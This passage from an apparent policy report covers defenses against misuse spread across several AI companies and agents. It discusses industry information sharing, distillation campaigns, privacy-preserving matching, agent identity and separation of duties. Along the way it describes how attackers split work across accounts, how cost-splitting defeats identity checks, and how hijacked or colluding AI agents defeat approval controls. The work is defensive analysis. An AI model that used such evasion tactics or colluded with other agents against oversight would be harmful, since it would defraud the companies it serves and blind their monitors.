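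These outputs suggest that the project is useful to investigators, but they don't measure its recall or false positive rate. To protect privacy, the banks also share only accounts with several clear signs of crime, so the pool leaves out accounts that look normal at every bank, which are the ones for which pooling would matter most.

### What AI companies share

An attacker can also divide work among several companies' AI models. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes a Russian-origin influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's model. Only someone with both companies' records could connect the prompts to the videos. Distillation attacks have also targeted several companies. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a letter to a House committee on February 12, 2026, and Anthropic made the same accusation eleven days later. Toner (2026)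 told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such attacks.

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, lists jailbreaks, information about possible attackers and technical signs of cyberattacks as examples of what members may share. The Forum reports that members have shared information in all three categories.

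Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the companies pool their request logs. A warning about a known attacker helps another company search its own records, as the matching credentials did in the Hugging Face incident, but only after someone has recognized the attacker.

Sources disagree about whether US companies are cooperating against distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that US companies are not collaborating to stop it. The second claim seems too broad, but the article quotes testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that may explain the difference. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing ways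 to detect distillation, and that they had not yet talked about countermeasures.

The Forum also doesn't include SpaceXAI or any startups, although it plans to try sharing with other companies. No company has logs for a model that an attacker downloads and runs on their own computers.

### Competition and privacy law

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors because they might work together to fix prices or shut out rivals. If several AI companies agreed to ban the same customer, a court might consider it a boycott. In 2015, the US Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, but ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal had been held up. Just Security argues that the 2015 law doesn't cover the new risks from AI. The written *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under existing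 law.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill two U.S. senators introduced in July, would go further by protecting companies that exchange information in good faith solely to reduce certain AI security risks. These include distillation by China and three other countries, help with cyber weapons, and loss of control over an AI system, but don't seem to include click farms or ordinary fraud. A company would have to prove its purpose in court and limit other uses of the information it received. The protection excludes boycotts, so each company should probably decide for itself whom to ban.

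The bill would also let companies agree to delay AI development or releases, which is much more controversial. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown pact. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration is hostile to an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about slowing or coordinating releases opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. These objections don't apply to exchanging lists of stolen keys, and a bill limited to sharing might face less opposition. The Just Security article favors the combined bill, but it was written by people who advised the bill's sponsors.

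Privacy law is the larger obstacle in Europe. Five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to jointly monitor their customers' payments. In 2024 they decided to wind it down because its model was incompatible with new EU rules (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that the rules still allow joint monitoring, but only of high-risk transaction data. A commentary on Privacy-Web welcomed the change, arguing that banks had begun to act like investigators rather than gatekeepers. As with the UK project, limiting joint monitoring to high-risk data protects ordinary customers but leaves out plans made up of normal steps.

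### Matching without revealing the records

Companies can sometimes find what their records have in common without showing each other the rest. Exchanging fingerprints of network addresses wouldn't be enough, because the older type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer could calculate the fingerprint of every one. *Private set intersection*, which Aurora mentions but didn't test, avoids this. One version works as follows:

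1. Companies A and B use the same public formula to turn each item *x*, such as a card number, into a number *h*(*x*).
2. A raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, B raises its numbers to a secret power *b*, and they exchange the results.
3. Each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.

An item that both companies hold becomes *h*(*x*)^(*ab*) on both lists, so each can see which of its own items match. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes working out the secret powers infeasible. Neither company learns the other's unmatched items, but each learns how many items the other submitted.

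The companies could also share only totals. If hundreds of accounts at each company send variations of the same prompt, a combined count could reveal a campaign without naming any customer. Each company would then investigate its own accounts.

These methods answer part of the privacy objection and may reduce antitrust risk, since the companies reveal much less about their customers. But BIS warns that encrypted personal data may still count as personal data if someone with the key can trace it to an individual. Private matching also finds only links that are already in the data, so it misses an attacker who uses a different card and address at each company. It might also link hundreds of unrelated customers who all paid with the same reseller's card.

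### Identities for agents

Verified identities could supply some of the missing links. An *agent identifier* is a credential that an AI agent presents to the services it uses. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, so that others could look up information about that instance. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to link an agent to the person responsible for it. Under their proposal, the agent carries three digitally signed records: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one lists what the user has authorized the agent to do.

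Standards work has mostly adapted existing tools for logging in and delegating access. In 2025, the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, added authorization rules based on OAuth, which lets an app use someone's account without their password. The Internet Engineering Task Force formed a group that year to develop ways for automated programs to sign their web requests. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST proposed a project on applying identity standards to agents. Signatures can show that a request came from a particular operator, but not whether two operators are working together.

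Identity checks also make new accounts more expensive. Suppose each verified account costs an attacker $50. The 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns would cost $1.2 million. If the companies behind them could get only 240 accounts, each account would have to make about 67,000 exchanges instead of 670, which would be much easier to notice. But an attacker who needs only four requests could use a separate account for each and spend just $200.

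An attacker who can't easily replace accounts also has to keep using the same ones. The defender might then collect 25 sessions per agent over a month, which was enough for a reasonable chance of detecting the 36 colluders in the earlier example.

### Stolen, rented and missing identities

Launderers get around banks' identity checks by recruiting *money mules*, people who move money through their own accounts, sometimes without knowing where it came from. A verified customer of an AI company could similarly rent out their account. Attackers can also steal credentials, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. In both cases, the verified identity is real but belongs to someone other than the person using the account. Verification may still help investigators by giving them an account holder to question.

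Identity verification could shut out honest users who lack accepted documents, and a journalist or someone hiding from an abusive partner may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A single identifier for every service would let companies or governments assemble a detailed record of someone's life. Requiring verification only for high-risk abilities, such as advanced hacking tools, would reduce these harms, but it wouldn't link the harmless-looking requests that an attacker can make without those abilities.

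Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, partly answer the surveillance objection. They let people prove to a service that they are real without revealing who they are. Each service can limit a person to one account, and each sees a different pseudonym. This would make it harder for someone to open ten accounts at one company, but it would deliberately prevent different companies from discovering that they have the same user. A system can't fully protect people from being linked across services and also link attackers that way, unless someone has the power to make exceptions.

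### Permissions that work without detection

Narrower permissions can stop a plan even if no monitor connects its parts. A company can give each agent a credential that covers only its current task and expires when the task should be finished. If the stolen key in the ShinyHunters case had expired after a day, the thieves would have needed a new one each day. The expiry wouldn't have helped if they could still reach the system that issued the keys.

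In the example of the three agents that leaked customer records, the company can't forbid bulk reads, because the support agent needs them for its daily summary. But it can limit the partner agent's uploads to names and addresses for current orders. A program that checks each upload against the order list would then reject the spreadsheet. This check wouldn't require tracing where the data came from, identifying the agents involved or establishing whether any of them meant harm.

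This works only when the defender controls the final action. An AI service can't check a program that a customer assembles on their own computer. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the intrusions took place on the targets' systems, so it was mostly the targets that could have limited what a stolen password allowed.

### A payment that needs two approvals

*Separation of duties* means no person or agent can complete a sensitive action alone. Suppose a company requires two approvals for any payment above $10,000, and a hijacked purchasing agent enters an $80,000 invoice from a fake supplier. One approving agent checks that somebody ordered the goods, and another checks that they arrived. If each wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent payments and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25% of them.

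| Approvers | Chance that the fraud succeeds |
|---|---|
| Two honest approvers | 0.25% |
| One honest and one colluding | 5% |
| Two colluding | 100% |
| Two chosen at random from 20, four of whom collude | 5% |

If both approvers collude, the rule provides no protection. The payment record still looks correct because it shows one agent entering the invoice and two others approving it. The same happens if one person controls both approvers' accounts, so the company has to know that the approvers are separate.

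Choosing approvers at random helps, because the colluders can't be sure of being chosen. In the last row, both approvers are colluders only 3.2% of the time. The rest of the risk comes from mistakes by honest approvers. But the success rate is still 20 times as high as with 20 honest approvers, and the colluders can try again if nobody investigates the rejected payments.

Approvers can also make the same mistake without colluding, for example if both use the same AI model and read the same forged delivery note. In the worst case they always err together, and the fraud succeeds 5% of the time instead of 0.25%. It would be safer for one of them to check a different source, such as the warehouse's own records.

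The hijacked agent could also split the $80,000 into ten payments of $8,000, none of which needs approval. To prevent this, the company can apply the limit to the total paid to each supplier over a month. But if the payments go to ten apparently unrelated suppliers, the company, like the banks, has to find out whether one person controls all ten.
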